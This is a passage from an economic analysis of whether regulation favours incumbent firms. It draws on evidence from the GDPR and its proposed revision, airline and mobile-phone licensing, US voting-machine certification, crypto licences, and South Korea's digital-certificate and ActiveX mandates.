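Peukert and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, which let them account for trends before the law. After enforcement began, the number of outside servers a site contacted fell 8.1 per cent for sites with EU audiences and 2.4 per cent for other sites, many of which had no legal duty to comply. Google's market share rose significantly, while other vendors' shares stayed level or fell. The published version, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), adds that the changes were especially large among less popular websites.

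The data came from computers in California, a possible weakness because some sites load fewer vendors for European visitors. The researchers checked this with a second source that recorded visits from both the EU and the United States. Across 775 sites, the number of outside servers fell by 16.7 per cent for EU visitors and 16.6 per cent for US visitors, so location made almost no difference to the decline.

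Both studies found that Google gained, but they differ on how long the changes lasted. Peukert and colleagues' model projects that sites with EU audiences take 22 months to return to their earlier number of outside connections, compared with about six months in the other study. Their data end six months after enforcement began. They also found a more lasting drop in cookies from outside vendors, the connections most likely to involve personal data.

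### Apps, investment and profits

Vendor studies mostly follow firms that already have customers. To study entry, the economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by about half. Most of the apps that left had few users.

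The fall in entry matters more for competition, but its effect depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can predict this well, they drop only their weakest ideas and the hits still appear. If success is unpredictable, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of future hits. Janssen and colleagues think success is hard to predict, and estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. This estimate comes from a model of the app market and does not count the value people place on privacy.

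Investors seem to have become more cautious as well. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that technology start-ups in the EU attracted fewer investment deals and less money after May 2018, relative to those in the United States. According to Johnson's review, funding fell most for ventures that relied more heavily on data. This suggests that the law caused the drop, because a general slowdown in Europe would have affected other start-ups too. But the comparison exaggerates Europe's loss if investors moved their money to the United States. When a fund puts €1 million into a Boston company instead of a Berlin one, the gap grows by €2 million, although Europe has lost only €1 million.

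Using records from a large cloud-computing company, Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 per cent less computing. They estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. Most firms' total costs would rise by much less. If data accounts for 5 per cent of a firm's spending, a 20 per cent rise in its cost adds at most 1 per cent to the total.

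Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms around the world that depended on European customers to different degrees. Their 2022 working paper found that exposure to the law reduced profits by 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent. The largest technology companies were almost unaffected, while small technology companies' profits fell by nearly twice the average. A journal published the study in 2024, and later citations give different figures, so the 8 per cent should be attributed to the 2022 version. The contrast between large and small firms is more directly relevant to the burden claim.

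### Why the estimates are uncertain

The GDPR took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so researchers cannot compare European countries that adopted it early with those that adopted it late. Firms outside Europe are a poor control group because many of them also changed their practices. Peukert and colleagues found a fall of 8.1 per cent at sites with EU audiences and 2.4 per cent at sites without them. If the law did not cause the smaller fall, its effect on sites with EU audiences was 8.1 − 2.4 = 5.7 per cent. If it caused both falls, its effect on those sites was the full 8.1 per cent.

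A study that starts its comparison in May 2018 also misses some of the law's effects, because firms had two years to prepare and some presumably spent money or dropped products before then. Others complied late or only in part. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 national regulators said they had too few staff, too little money or inadequate technology. The studies therefore measure the law as regulators enforced it in its first years, and strict enforcement could produce larger or different effects.

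The law also affects the data that researchers use. Suppose a website's software counts all of its 1,000 daily visitors. If 100 of them refuse tracking after the law takes effect, the count falls to 900, even though just as many people visit. The people who consent may also differ from those who refuse, for example by buying more, so average spending per recorded visitor could rise while the site's income stays the same.

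### Gains in privacy

The law aimed to make firms collect and keep less data, so some of the burdens it placed on them are also signs that it worked. The 26 per cent fall in stored data raised costs for European firms, but it also left them with less information to misuse or lose. Peukert and colleagues found that cookies from outside vendors fell by 12.8 per cent at sites with EU audiences and by 5.5 per cent elsewhere, so people outside Europe gained some protection too. More vendors also disclosed whether they collected and shared personal data.

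At the same time, a few companies came to hold a larger share of the personal data that websites still passed on. In the first week, concentration rose by 19.3 per cent among vendors that probably used personal data, compared with 5.6 per cent among the rest. The shift reduced the risk of a leak from an obscure advertising firm, but it did little to limit how much Google knows about people, since Google lost some sites while most of its rivals lost more.

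Economists have no agreed way to weigh these gains against the costs. Researchers can survey people about how much they value control over their data, but Johnson notes that effects on consumers are much harder to measure than effects on firms. Policymakers do not always consult existing research. When the US Federal Trade Commission recommended a similar law in 2024, it cited no academic work on consumer privacy in marketing or economics, according to *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing*.

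### Whether the law's age made a difference

The evidence so far mainly supports the burden claim, at least for small technology firms and for the early months, and offers little support for the fixity claim. If the GDPR became a greater barrier simply by staying the same, concentration among vendors should have kept rising after May 2018, but it fell back while the text did not change. That comparison covers only six months, which is too short for much new technology to appear. Most of the studies cover the first few years at most, and none separates the effect of the law's age from the effect of its requirements.

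The GDPR sets out broad duties without prescribing a technology, so regulators and courts decide what it means for a new product, and the law has changed more in practice than in its text. In November 2018 the EU's data protection board clarified when a foreign website counts as targeting Europeans. In 2020 the European Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that had let certified American companies receive Europeans' data, and four national regulators later ruled against the use of Google Analytics because it sent data to the United States. Those rulings hurt Google, an incumbent, and gave European rivals an opportunity.

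New interpretations can keep an old law workable, but they make it harder for firms to plan. Peukert and colleagues point out that courts usually take several years to settle disputes over new legal terms. A start-up may have to choose its product and vendors before the courts rule, while a large company can pay for legal advice and change course later. A law whose text stayed the same may therefore not have given entrants the certainty that defenders of stable rules have in mind.

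Europe's cookie consent requirement is a better candidate for a rule that has aged badly. It comes from the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which since 2009 has required websites to obtain consent before placing most cookies on a visitor's device. Unlike the GDPR's general duties, it applies to a specific act, storing or reading information on a device, even if a site is only counting its visitors. EU institutions argued for years about how to modernize it. The GDPR then gave the requirement much more force by raising the possible fines.

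Britain may eventually provide a direct test of the claim that static regulation favours incumbents. It kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, then amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, while the EU's text stayed the same. The comparison would be imperfect because Brexit affected British start-ups in many other ways, and British companies that sell in the EU still have to follow the EU's version.

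### The proposal to revise the law

The EU left the GDPR's main provisions unchanged from 2016 to 2025. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed a limited amendment that would exempt companies with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their data processing, unless the processing was high-risk. The existing exemption covers only companies with fewer than 250 employees and has more exceptions. The higher limit would help firms of roughly the size that Trebbi and colleagues found to bear the heaviest relative burden in the United States.

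A much broader proposal, the Digital Omnibus, followed in November 2025. It would amend the GDPR, the cookie rule and the Data Act, and a separate part deals with the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its backers promised the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual.

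In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon traces the pressure for change to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness and other official reviews, and to member states that wanted a "clear, simple, smart and innovation- and SME-friendly regulatory framework". Berjon accepts that Europe's rules have become too complicated but thinks most of the proposed changes would make them less reliable for business. Business groups wanted the reform to go further. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, began to retreat from parts of it, the Swedish employers' organization Svenskt Näringsliv objected in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

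Organized business asked for changes to the law, although regulatory lock-in should make firms defend an old rule. Regulators and privacy campaigners were the main public defenders of the existing text. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the narrower definition of personal data. In November 2026, a year after the proposal, a broad coalition urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). But business associations have members of every size, so their position does not show whether the largest technology companies would gain or lose from a revision.

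Looser rules would not necessarily help entrants. An exemption from cookie consent for counting visitors could help small analytics firms, since websites could then use them without interrupting visitors. Making it easier to train AI models on personal data might instead favor the companies that already hold the most data. According to Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment, so these effects are largely conjecture.

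The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the narrower definition of personal data and kept the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They supported dropping the consent requirement for cookies that measure a site's audience, protect a device or are necessary for a service. They also backed clearer grounds for using personal data in AI training, and would allow some use of sensitive data under new safeguards.

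Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and cookie provisions, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Parliament approved the AI part separately in June 2026, but its work on the data protection part has stalled. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in early December that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the European People's Party, its largest group. Firms must follow the 2016 text until Parliament and the member states agree on a new one.

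## Licences, certification and exemptions for existing firms

Under the GDPR, a firm can start trading without asking a regulator first. In other markets it must apply for permission, supply the evidence the regulator demands and wait for a decision. The firm may have to apply again when the permission expires or when it releases a new version of the product.

Licensing can put an entrant at a disadvantage at every stage. The firm has to pay its staff while it waits for approval and has nothing to sell. If the law gives the regulator wide discretion, investors find it hard to judge the odds of approval. The criteria may also favour existing firms. When Arkansas invited bids for new voting machines in 2015, it asked for five years of audited accounts, three successful statewide installations and proof of a nationwide presence. *The Business of Voting* (Hitt, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2017)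 reports that only three vendors replied and the largest one won. Arkansas set those conditions as a buyer, but a licensing authority could write similar ones.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a firm spends *b* a month while it waits for approval, and its new product would then earn *p* a month until some fixed date when a newer technology replaces it. If the firm already sells an older product that earns *k* a month, and the new one would take its place, a delay of *T* months costs

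*T* × (*b* + *p* − *k*).

A 12-month wait costs an entrant $6 million if it spends $200,000 a month and forgoes an expected profit of $300,000 a month, since it has no older product and *k* is zero. With the same spending and expected profit, an incumbent whose older product earns $250,000 a month loses $3 million, although the regulator treats both firms alike.

The formula overstates the loss if the new product has no expiry date, because the profits then arrive late instead of disappearing. It understates the loss for a firm that runs out of money. An entrant that has raised $3 million can spend $200,000 a month for 15 months. It would survive a 12-month wait but go bankrupt during a 20-month one. An unpredictable wait can therefore do more damage than a long wait of known length.

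### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

The US Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard example of a licensing body that protected incumbents. Under a 1938 law, an airline needed a certificate for each route. The 16 existing "trunk" airlines, the main scheduled carriers, could obtain "grandfather" certificates by showing that they had already been flying. The authorities checked such claims. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) records that Condor Air Lines applied for a grandfather certificate between Alameda and Monterey and did not get one. From 1938 to the mid-1970s, the Board and its predecessor refused nearly 100 petitions for new service and admitted no new trunk airline.

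The Board did admit some new airlines, licensing local ones on smaller routes from the 1940s. It had no power over flights within a single state, so Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas could operate without its approval. They charged much less than the Board's airlines did for similar distances, which is good evidence that the Board's control of entry and prices made passengers pay more.

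Congress had intended to give airlines some protection from the start. In 1938 railways still dominated passenger travel, and according to FindLaw (1998), lawmakers thought the young airline industry needed protection and subsidy to develop. A Board that carried out this policy faithfully would have favoured the trunk airlines even without being captured. Wikipedia's *Trunk carrier* gives the usual explanation, regulatory capture, in which the Board ran much of the industry in the trunk airlines' interests.

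How the Board used its discretion seems to have mattered more than the age of the statute, which allowed it both to exclude new airlines and to begin admitting them. The case still seems to lend the fixity claim some support, because the law stayed in place as the original reason for protection faded. When Congress passed a new aviation act in 1958, the year American airlines began flying jets across the Atlantic, it kept the Board's role with little change, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. But the Board started to relax its control of entry before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Its chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment with open entry in 1975, and his successor, Alfred Kahn, went further.

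### The late arrival of mobile telephones

Delay also harms customers. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what American consumers lost because mobile telephones reached them late. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not decide who should use the radio spectrum it controlled. AT&T, which had invented the system, wanted a single network in each city. Potential rivals wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T. The FCC eventually allowed two networks per city, and service began in Chicago in late 1983, seven to ten years later than Hausman thinks it could have.

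Hausman's method treats a missing product as one with a price so high that nobody buys it. The gain from its arrival is the area between the demand curve and the actual price. Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas for 1989 to 1993, and found that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced subscriptions by about 0.51 per cent. If demand follows a straight line, the gain is a triangle whose area equals yearly revenue divided by twice this elasticity. Mobile companies took in about $24 billion a year, so consumers gained 24 / (2 × 0.51), or roughly $24 billion a year. A curved line, which allows for some people who would pay very high prices, raised the estimate to $50 billion.

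Hausman then asked what consumers would have gained in 1983 if the service had already been running for ten years. Assuming prices 50 per cent higher than in 1994, he estimated the loss for that year at $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand was also only half as large. He put the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

That $50 billion estimate is very uncertain, although even a fifth of it would be a large loss. Its standard error is $22.6 billion, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $6 billion to $94 billion. The method also applies demand from the 1990s to earlier years, when handsets were bigger and more expensive. Hausman had testified for local telephone companies in an FCC proceeding, though on a different rule.

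The delay is weaker evidence of an advantage for incumbents, because the FCC held up AT&T too. The licensing that followed is a better test. In most cities the local telephone company started a year or two before its rival, because the FCC took longer to choose the second licensee. Hausman found that this head start did no lasting harm to competition. The rivals could resell the first network's service while they waited, and by 1996 many of them had more subscribers than the telephone companies.

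Approval can also slow an incumbent's own new products. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* examined services in Indiana before and after the state moved away from regulating the telephone company's rate of return. After the change, the company created new services at three times the old rate, and the expected delay in approval nearly disappeared.

### How long voting machines take to certify

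Voting machines are a more recent case, involving a new entrant and a complete change of rules. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) publishes guidelines and certifies systems that meet them. Compliance is voluntary at the federal level, but Hitt and colleagues counted 12 states that required full federal certification and another 25 that required testing, either to federal standards or by a federally accredited laboratory.

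The EAC adopted guidelines in 2005 and replaced them on 10 February 2021, according to its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). It first certified a system to the new version more than four years later, on 7 July 2025, according to its *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). Hart InterCivic made that system. By the autumn of 2026, the EAC had certified only four systems to that version.

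A manufacturer first registers, applies and hires an accredited laboratory, which drafts a test plan for the EAC to approve. The laboratory then tests the system and writes a report, which the EAC must also approve. Finally, the laboratory rebuilds the software in a secure setting, and the manufacturer provides tools that let officials identify the certified version. Clear Ballot, a small vendor, notes that only two laboratories do this work and that each vendor can have only one system in federal testing at a time.

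VotingWorks, a nonprofit that publishes its software code, went through this process as a newcomer. A project plan filed with the EAC (2025) scheduled the work from 16 January to 18 September 2025. The EAC approved the test report on 27 August 2026 (*Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report*, 2026), and VotingWorks (2026) announced its certificate on 28 September. The work took 20 months instead of the planned eight. At the spending assumed in the earlier example, the extra year would have cost $2.4 million in cash alone.

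Some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous passages in the guidelines, which vendors can ask the EAC to clarify during testing. VotingWorks' *Accessibility in Modern Voting Systems* (2025) reports that another vendor asked whether a system could include a ballot-marking device that supported only a small part of the new accessibility requirements. The answer could affect the designs of competitors already in testing.

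VotingWorks could earn some money before it had a federal certificate. It began a pilot in Mississippi in 2019, and by early 2025 it had contracts with five counties there and with at least 40 towns and two cities in New Hampshire, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks' publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025). New Hampshire had approved the machines on condition that they received federal certification by the end of 2026, and VotingWorks met that deadline with three months to spare. It also received donations, which it still needed after certification, although it expects sales alone to support it within a few years.

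The largest vendors were slower to meet the new version. The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) showed ES&S and Liberty Vote (formerly Dominion) still in testing in late November 2026.

| System | Vendor | Application accepted | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VxSuite 4.0 | VotingWorks | January 2025 | September 2026 |
| Verity Vanguard 1.1 | Hart InterCivic | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Frontier 1.0 | Liberty Vote | February 2026 | In testing |
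| EVS 7.0.0.0 | ES&S | March 2026 | In testing |
| Optio 1.0 | Unisyn | April 2026 | In testing |

### Certification or a small market?

In 2016, ES&S machines served 43.8 per cent of registered voters in places with electronic voting equipment, Dominion's 37.3 per cent and Hart's 11.0 per cent. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 3,430, far above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Vendors told Hitt and colleagues that certification caused enormous development costs and delays. TrustTheVote's *Voting System (De)certification*, written by advocates of open-source voting technology, calls the cost "a huge barrier to entry". Outsiders can hardly check the cost because no major vendor publishes its accounts.

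The voting machine market would probably be concentrated even without certification. The industry earned about $300 million a year, and Microsoft's senior cryptographer told the researchers that the company had little interest in such a small market. Machines last 10 to 15 years, so a vendor that misses one county's tender may wait more than a decade for the next. Many states and groups of counties also buy from a single supplier. Demand jumped after Congress authorized $3 billion for new machines in 2002. As the money ran out, the larger vendors bought the smaller ones, and Dominion acquired two competitors in 2010.

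The timing is inconclusive because the EAC's full certification programme took effect in January 2007, during the same period. VotingWorks' early sales are more informative, since even where it could sell without a federal certificate, it won only a small part of the market in its first six years. Comparing the number of vendors in states that require federal certification with the number in states that do not would be a stronger test.

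The two explanations also reinforce each other, because certification is a fixed cost and a newcomer to this market has few sales to cover it. If certification costs $3 million, it takes half the annual revenue of a newcomer with 2 per cent of a $300 million market, but only 5 per cent if the market is ten times as large.

Certification also helps newcomers. According to the EAC's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025), it lets states buy tested systems without paying for their own tests. An entrant can therefore show many buyers the same certificate, as VotingWorks now does on its website.

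A certificate is worth most to a firm without a reputation. Suppose a sound machine is worth 100 to a county, a faulty one costs it 200, and the county believes that 30 per cent of unknown vendors sell faulty machines. The county would pay an unknown vendor at most 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. If testing reliably excluded faulty machines, the county would pay up to 100. A trusted incumbent could charge nearly that much without a certificate, so in this example testing helps honest entrants more than incumbents.

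### Exemptions for existing products

The 2021 guidelines did not require incumbents to withdraw their old systems. New systems had to meet them from 15 November 2023, but the EAC (2023) still accepted limited maintenance changes to existing systems under the earlier version. ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists security updates, bug fixes and replacements for obsolete parts among the permitted changes. Vendors can also add components that meet the 2021 guidelines while keeping a system's old certification.

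In the nearly 20 months between the November 2023 deadline and the first certificate under the new version, only updates to systems from ES&S and Dominion gained certification, according to the EAC's list. Clear Ballot obtained a certificate under the 2005 guidelines as late as November 2025. Old systems also have no fixed end date. Under *NOC 26-01* (2026), the EAC removes one from its list only when no jurisdiction uses it and the manufacturer no longer supports it.

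The economist Robert Stavins analysed such exemptions in a 2006 article, *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. US air pollution law set stricter standards for new power plants and factories than for old ones, which made it profitable to keep the old ones running. If an old plant costs 100 a year to run and a new one costs 80, the owner would normally replace the old plant. But if the law requires only new plants to have equipment costing 30 a year, the new plant costs 110 and the owner keeps the old one. If the old plant emits 10 tonnes of pollution and a new one would emit 6 even without the equipment, the rule causes more pollution than having no rule would.

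Lawmakers have reasons to exempt existing plants and products. Modifying an old plant costs more than changing the design of one that hasn't been built. Without an exemption, counties that had just bought voting machines would have had to replace them before they wore out. Blocking security updates to old machines would also have been dangerous. But an exemption with no end date gives incumbents a lasting advantage, as it did in the entry model.

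Voting machines fit poorly with the claim that fixed rules favour incumbents. While the 2005 guidelines stayed in force, incumbents and entrants had to meet the same standard. The revision raised the standard for entrants but let incumbents keep selling older designs. Updating a rule can therefore widen the gap between incumbents and entrants if the new version applies only to new designs.

### Crypto-asset licences

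New York's BitLicense, which took effect in June 2015, was one of the first licences written specifically for businesses that hold or exchange digital currencies. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost of applying at about $100,000. Existing firms that applied within 45 days of the rule taking effect could keep serving New Yorkers while they waited for a decision, whereas new firms needed the licence before they could start.

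The regulator received 22 applications in the first round. It issued one licence in 2015, to the payments company Circle, a second in June 2016 and a third, to the exchange Coinbase, in January 2017. Bitstamp received its licence only in 2019. A few other firms entered through an existing type of trust company charter. At least ten firms, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New York when the rule took effect.

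Screening protected some customers. The exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022 after misusing its customers' money, had no BitLicense and so could not legally serve New Yorkers. But a licence did not guarantee good conduct. In January 2023 the regulator fined Coinbase, a licensed exchange, $50 million for weak controls against money laundering.

New York later made entry easier but kept the licence. From 2020 a newcomer could obtain a conditional licence by working with a firm that already had approval. PayPal, an established company new to the crypto market, was the first to do so. The arrangement can spare an entrant years of waiting, but only if an incumbent cooperates.

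The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required service providers to hold a licence since 30 December 2024. Firms that already operated legally under national rules could continue until 1 July 2026, unless a regulator decided on their application sooner or their country set an earlier date. The Netherlands gave them only six months. New firms had no transition period. The law gives regulators 25 working days to check whether an application is complete and 40 working days to decide once it is, so repeated requests for documents can still delay an applicant.

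About 40 service providers had licences by July 2025, while Poland's earlier national register alone had listed more than 1,000 firms. The difference does not measure exits, because registration in Poland was cheap and many of the firms may never have been active. The law also lowers some of an entrant's costs while raising others. A licence from one member state is valid in all 27, so a small firm that once had to deal with a different regime in each country can now reach the whole EU market with a single application.

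## Laws that prescribe a particular technology

Some laws name the technology that firms must use, whereas the rules for voting machines allow any design that passes the tests. A law's age should matter most when it names a technology, because the text still requires that technology as it becomes outdated.

A law that prescribes a technology typically names a method that is good at the time. Firms build their products on that method and customers get used to it, while other methods have no legal standing, however well they work. When better methods appear, only new legislation can replace the prescribed one, and the firms that invested in it have reason to resist the change.

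### How a mandate differs from ordinary lock-in

A technology can outlast better rivals without help from the law. Economists call this path dependence: early and perhaps accidental choices determine which technology a market ends up with. Paul David made the idea famous in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard, which he argued had survived because typists had learned it and employers had bought machines to suit them. W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. In his model, whichever gets ahead early can take the whole market, even if the other would have been better in the long run.

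Suppose a way of signing documents online is worth 10 to each user on its own, plus another 10 if everyone else uses it. A newer method is worth 16 on its own, plus the same 10 if everyone uses it. If everyone starts on the old method, nobody switches alone, because 16 is less than 20, even though everyone would get 26 if they all switched. But if the new method improves to 21 on its own, users will switch one by one. Its developer can also start with a small group that cares little about compatibility, or pay people to join. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed the evidence that the QWERTY keyboard was inferior, and doubted that markets often stay stuck with a much worse technology.

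A legal mandate closes these ways out. If a contract is valid only when signed by the old method, the new method has no value for that contract, whether its quality is 16, 21 or 100. Repealing the mandate restores ordinary lock-in. Users can again compare 16 with 20, and most stay with the old method. South Korea went through both stages.

### South Korea's digital certificates

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so browsers distributed abroad could use keys of only 40 bits, and later 56. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. A Korean government agency responded in 1998 with SEED, a cipher with a 128-bit key (Kim, Huh and Anderson, *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea*, 2011). According to ETRI's *Enabling Secure*, some people wanted to base the national system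 on foreign technology, but the state-funded institute built a domestic one between 1998 and 2000.

The Digital Signature Act followed in 1999. With a digital signature, the customer signs a payment with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. So that the bank could tell whose key it was, the Act had government-accredited authorities issue certificates linking each public key to a person. Twenty banks were offering internet banking on this system by the end of 2000. In 2002 the certificates became compulsory for much of internet banking and online shopping, according to Yun, Jeong and colleagues in *Too Much of a Good Thing*.

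Blythe notes that a companion law of 1999, the Framework Act on Electronic Commerce, recognized several forms of electronic signature. Keechang Kim, a law professor who campaigned against the system, may therefore overstate how closed the law was when he writes, in an essay for Standards University, that only an accredited certificate was enough where Korean law required a signature. In banking, though, the financial regulations required the certificate, so it was of little use to rival forms of signature that they were legally valid in general.

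Browsers did not support SEED, so banks had to give customers extra software. They chose ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run programs on the user's computer, but only in Internet Explorer on Windows. Park (2012), in *The Web Accessibility Crisis of Korea's Electronic Government*, finds little fault with the Act itself and blames the way officials and firms carried it out, since programmers could have used a more widely compatible language such as Java. But the required cipher had already ruled out using a browser without extra software, and ActiveX was the easy choice because nearly everybody had Internet Explorer.

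The original reason for SEED disappeared when the United States relaxed its export controls in January 2000 and browsers with 128-bit encryption became available soon afterwards. Korea kept the mandate and added to it. In 2005 a thief used a program that recorded keystrokes to steal a bank customer's certificate password, then took money from the account. The government responded the next year by requiring bank customers to install security programs, including one to protect the keyboard. Banks delivered these programs through ActiveX as well.

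### Internet Explorer's hold on Korea

| Date | Internet Explorer's share in Korea | Share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| December 2006 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| December 2008 | 98.7% | 72.9% |
| December 2010 | 94.5% | 57.1% |
| September 2015 | 67.8% | – |
| May 2022 (desktop) | 1.6% | – |

The figures up to 2010 come from Park, the 2015 figure from ETNews' *All Of ActiveX Will Be Removed From E-Government Sites By 2017*, and the last from Jang's *The end of the explorer*. They are based on different traffic counts, so small differences between them mean little.

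Internet Explorer had 91 per cent of the world market in 2004, so the Korean rules do not explain its initial dominance. The rules mattered when competitors arrived. Between 2004 and 2010, Internet Explorer's share fell by 34 percentage points worldwide but by only 5 in Korea. Firefox reached 23 per cent of the world market and less than 1 per cent of Korea's. Some of this gap may have other causes, such as Korean websites tested only in Internet Explorer, but customers who wanted to use Firefox for banking could not.

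Korea is better evidence for the fixity claim than the GDPR or voting machines. The browser requirement did little harm while almost everyone used the same browser anyway, but it put rivals at a growing disadvantage as the technology changed. Microsoft benefited most, although the signature law did not regulate it. Park reports that in January 2007 the home edition of Windows Vista cost about $300 in Korea and $199 in the United States. The difference suggests market power, but most people get Windows with a new computer, and Microsoft said it charged manufacturers the same price everywhere.

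The requirement caused a good deal of inconvenience, but it did not stop people from banking online. Korea had 57 million online bank accounts in September 2009, more than its population, and customers moved about $26 billion a day. Of the 80 people in a survey by Kim and colleagues who had used both Korean and foreign online banks, 56 preferred the foreign ones. Of the 24 who preferred Korean banks, 14 said those banks felt more secure. About half of the respondents used another browser for everything except banking. The respondents were volunteers, and a follow-up survey suggested that people who had used both kinds of bank were unusually young and well educated.

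That feeling was partly mistaken. Most customers kept their private keys on a hard disk or USB stick behind a password, and 63 per cent used the same or a similar password elsewhere. Two hackers in China captured passwords and stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts. The passwords unlocked the keys, so the signatures gave no further protection.

Shops suffered too, because foreigners had trouble getting a certificate. In March 2014 President Park Geun-hye complained that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the coat its heroine wore.

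### The certificate authorities

The government accredited six certificate authorities, later five. The Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute (KFTC) served banks, and KOSCOM served securities firms. A third, the Korea Information Certificate Authority, reports that it has 42.8 per cent of the market for corporate certificates and 41 per cent for individual ones, in an undated profile on the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Korea Information Certificate Authority Incorporated* page. More than 35 million certificates were in use by 2016. The authorities competed with each other, but a company with a different technology could not replace them in banking.

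Software firms that supplied the compulsory security programs also gained customers who had no choice. Keechang Kim writes that after a theft, banks could blame the victim's "gross negligence" and refuse a refund, and that judges sided with them because the statute described the certificates as secure. Kim is a leading opponent and hardly neutral, but the incentive he describes is plausible. A bank that used the official method had a defence in court that it would lose by switching to a better method.

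### Attempts at reform

Open Web, Keechang Kim's campaign group, sued KFTC for serving only Microsoft's customers. It lost in 2009, when the Supreme Court held that KFTC had done nothing illegal. Officials and certificate authorities told critics that supporting other software would be inefficient because 99 per cent of people used Windows and Internet Explorer, a share that the rules had helped to produce.

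The version of the Act published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2017) lists 12 amending acts since 2001, yet it still has a whole chapter on licensed certification authorities. The number of amendments can therefore be a poor measure of whether a law has kept up with technology.

Korea came under pressure to abandon ActiveX because smartphones could not run it and Microsoft left it out of its new Edge browser in 2015. President Park had called business leaders to her office in 2014 and urged them to stop using it, according to Korea Information Society (2017). In 2015 the government removed the legal duty to use accredited certificates or install security programs for internet banking. It also planned to remove ActiveX from government websites by 2017, but when Moon Jae-in became president in 2017, his administration was still promising to get rid of ActiveX.

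The accredited authorities kept their special status in the signature law until 10 December 2020, about 20 years after the problem that SEED was meant to solve had gone away. In 2018 the government drafted a bill to abolish that status, and the National Assembly passed the amendment on 20 May 2020 with 171 votes from the 173 members present, according to Lim, in *Abolition of Public Certification... Electronic Signature Act Amendment Passed by National Assembly*. The financial regulator, FSC (2020), told customers that they could now use any private certificate in place of the official one.

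### Entry after the mandate

After the legal duty to install security software ended in 2015, banks continued to require it as company policy. Developers replaced ActiveX with programs that run in the background and communicate with any browser. Yun and colleagues checked 17 leading banks and found that 13 said installation was compulsory, although two of those let customers log in without it. In their survey of 400 people, 97 per cent of those who banked online had installed such programs. They also inspected 48 people's computers and found an average of nine of the programs on each. They discovered 19 security flaws, since repaired, including one that let an attacker record keystrokes through software designed to prevent keystroke recording.

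They attribute the banks' behaviour to habit and the cost of changing systems. The earlier example would lead us to expect this, since repeal made alternatives legal but did not make switching cheaper.

Browser competition recovered much faster, because the replacement programs no longer tied customers to Internet Explorer. In January 2016 Internet Explorer still had more than 60 per cent of desktop use, according to Korea Information Society's *The "death of Internet Explorer" in Korea?* (2016). The same blog later reported that Chrome overtook it in early 2016, about four years later than worldwide, though that later comparison probably includes phones. By May 2022, weeks before Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, Chrome had 71 per cent of Korean desktop use, but some public bodies' websites still opened only in Internet Explorer.

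New firms also entered the certificate market. Figures from Asia Economy for the 2022 tax season show how often people used the main non-bank certificates to file their year-end claims:

| Certificate | Uses |
|---|---|
| Kakao (messaging and payments) | 9.79 million |
| PASS (the three mobile networks) | 2.79 million |
| Naver (search) | 1.22 million |
| Samsung Pass | 80,000 |
| Payco | 60,000 |

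Kakao's uses had grown by 66 per cent in a year. The firms in the table were new to the certificate market but not small. Kakao had 70 per cent of the group's uses, and the group's HHI was about 5,400. The start-up Toss also gained a foothold. In an announcement, Toss said its certificate had more than 26 million users, but it did not date the count.

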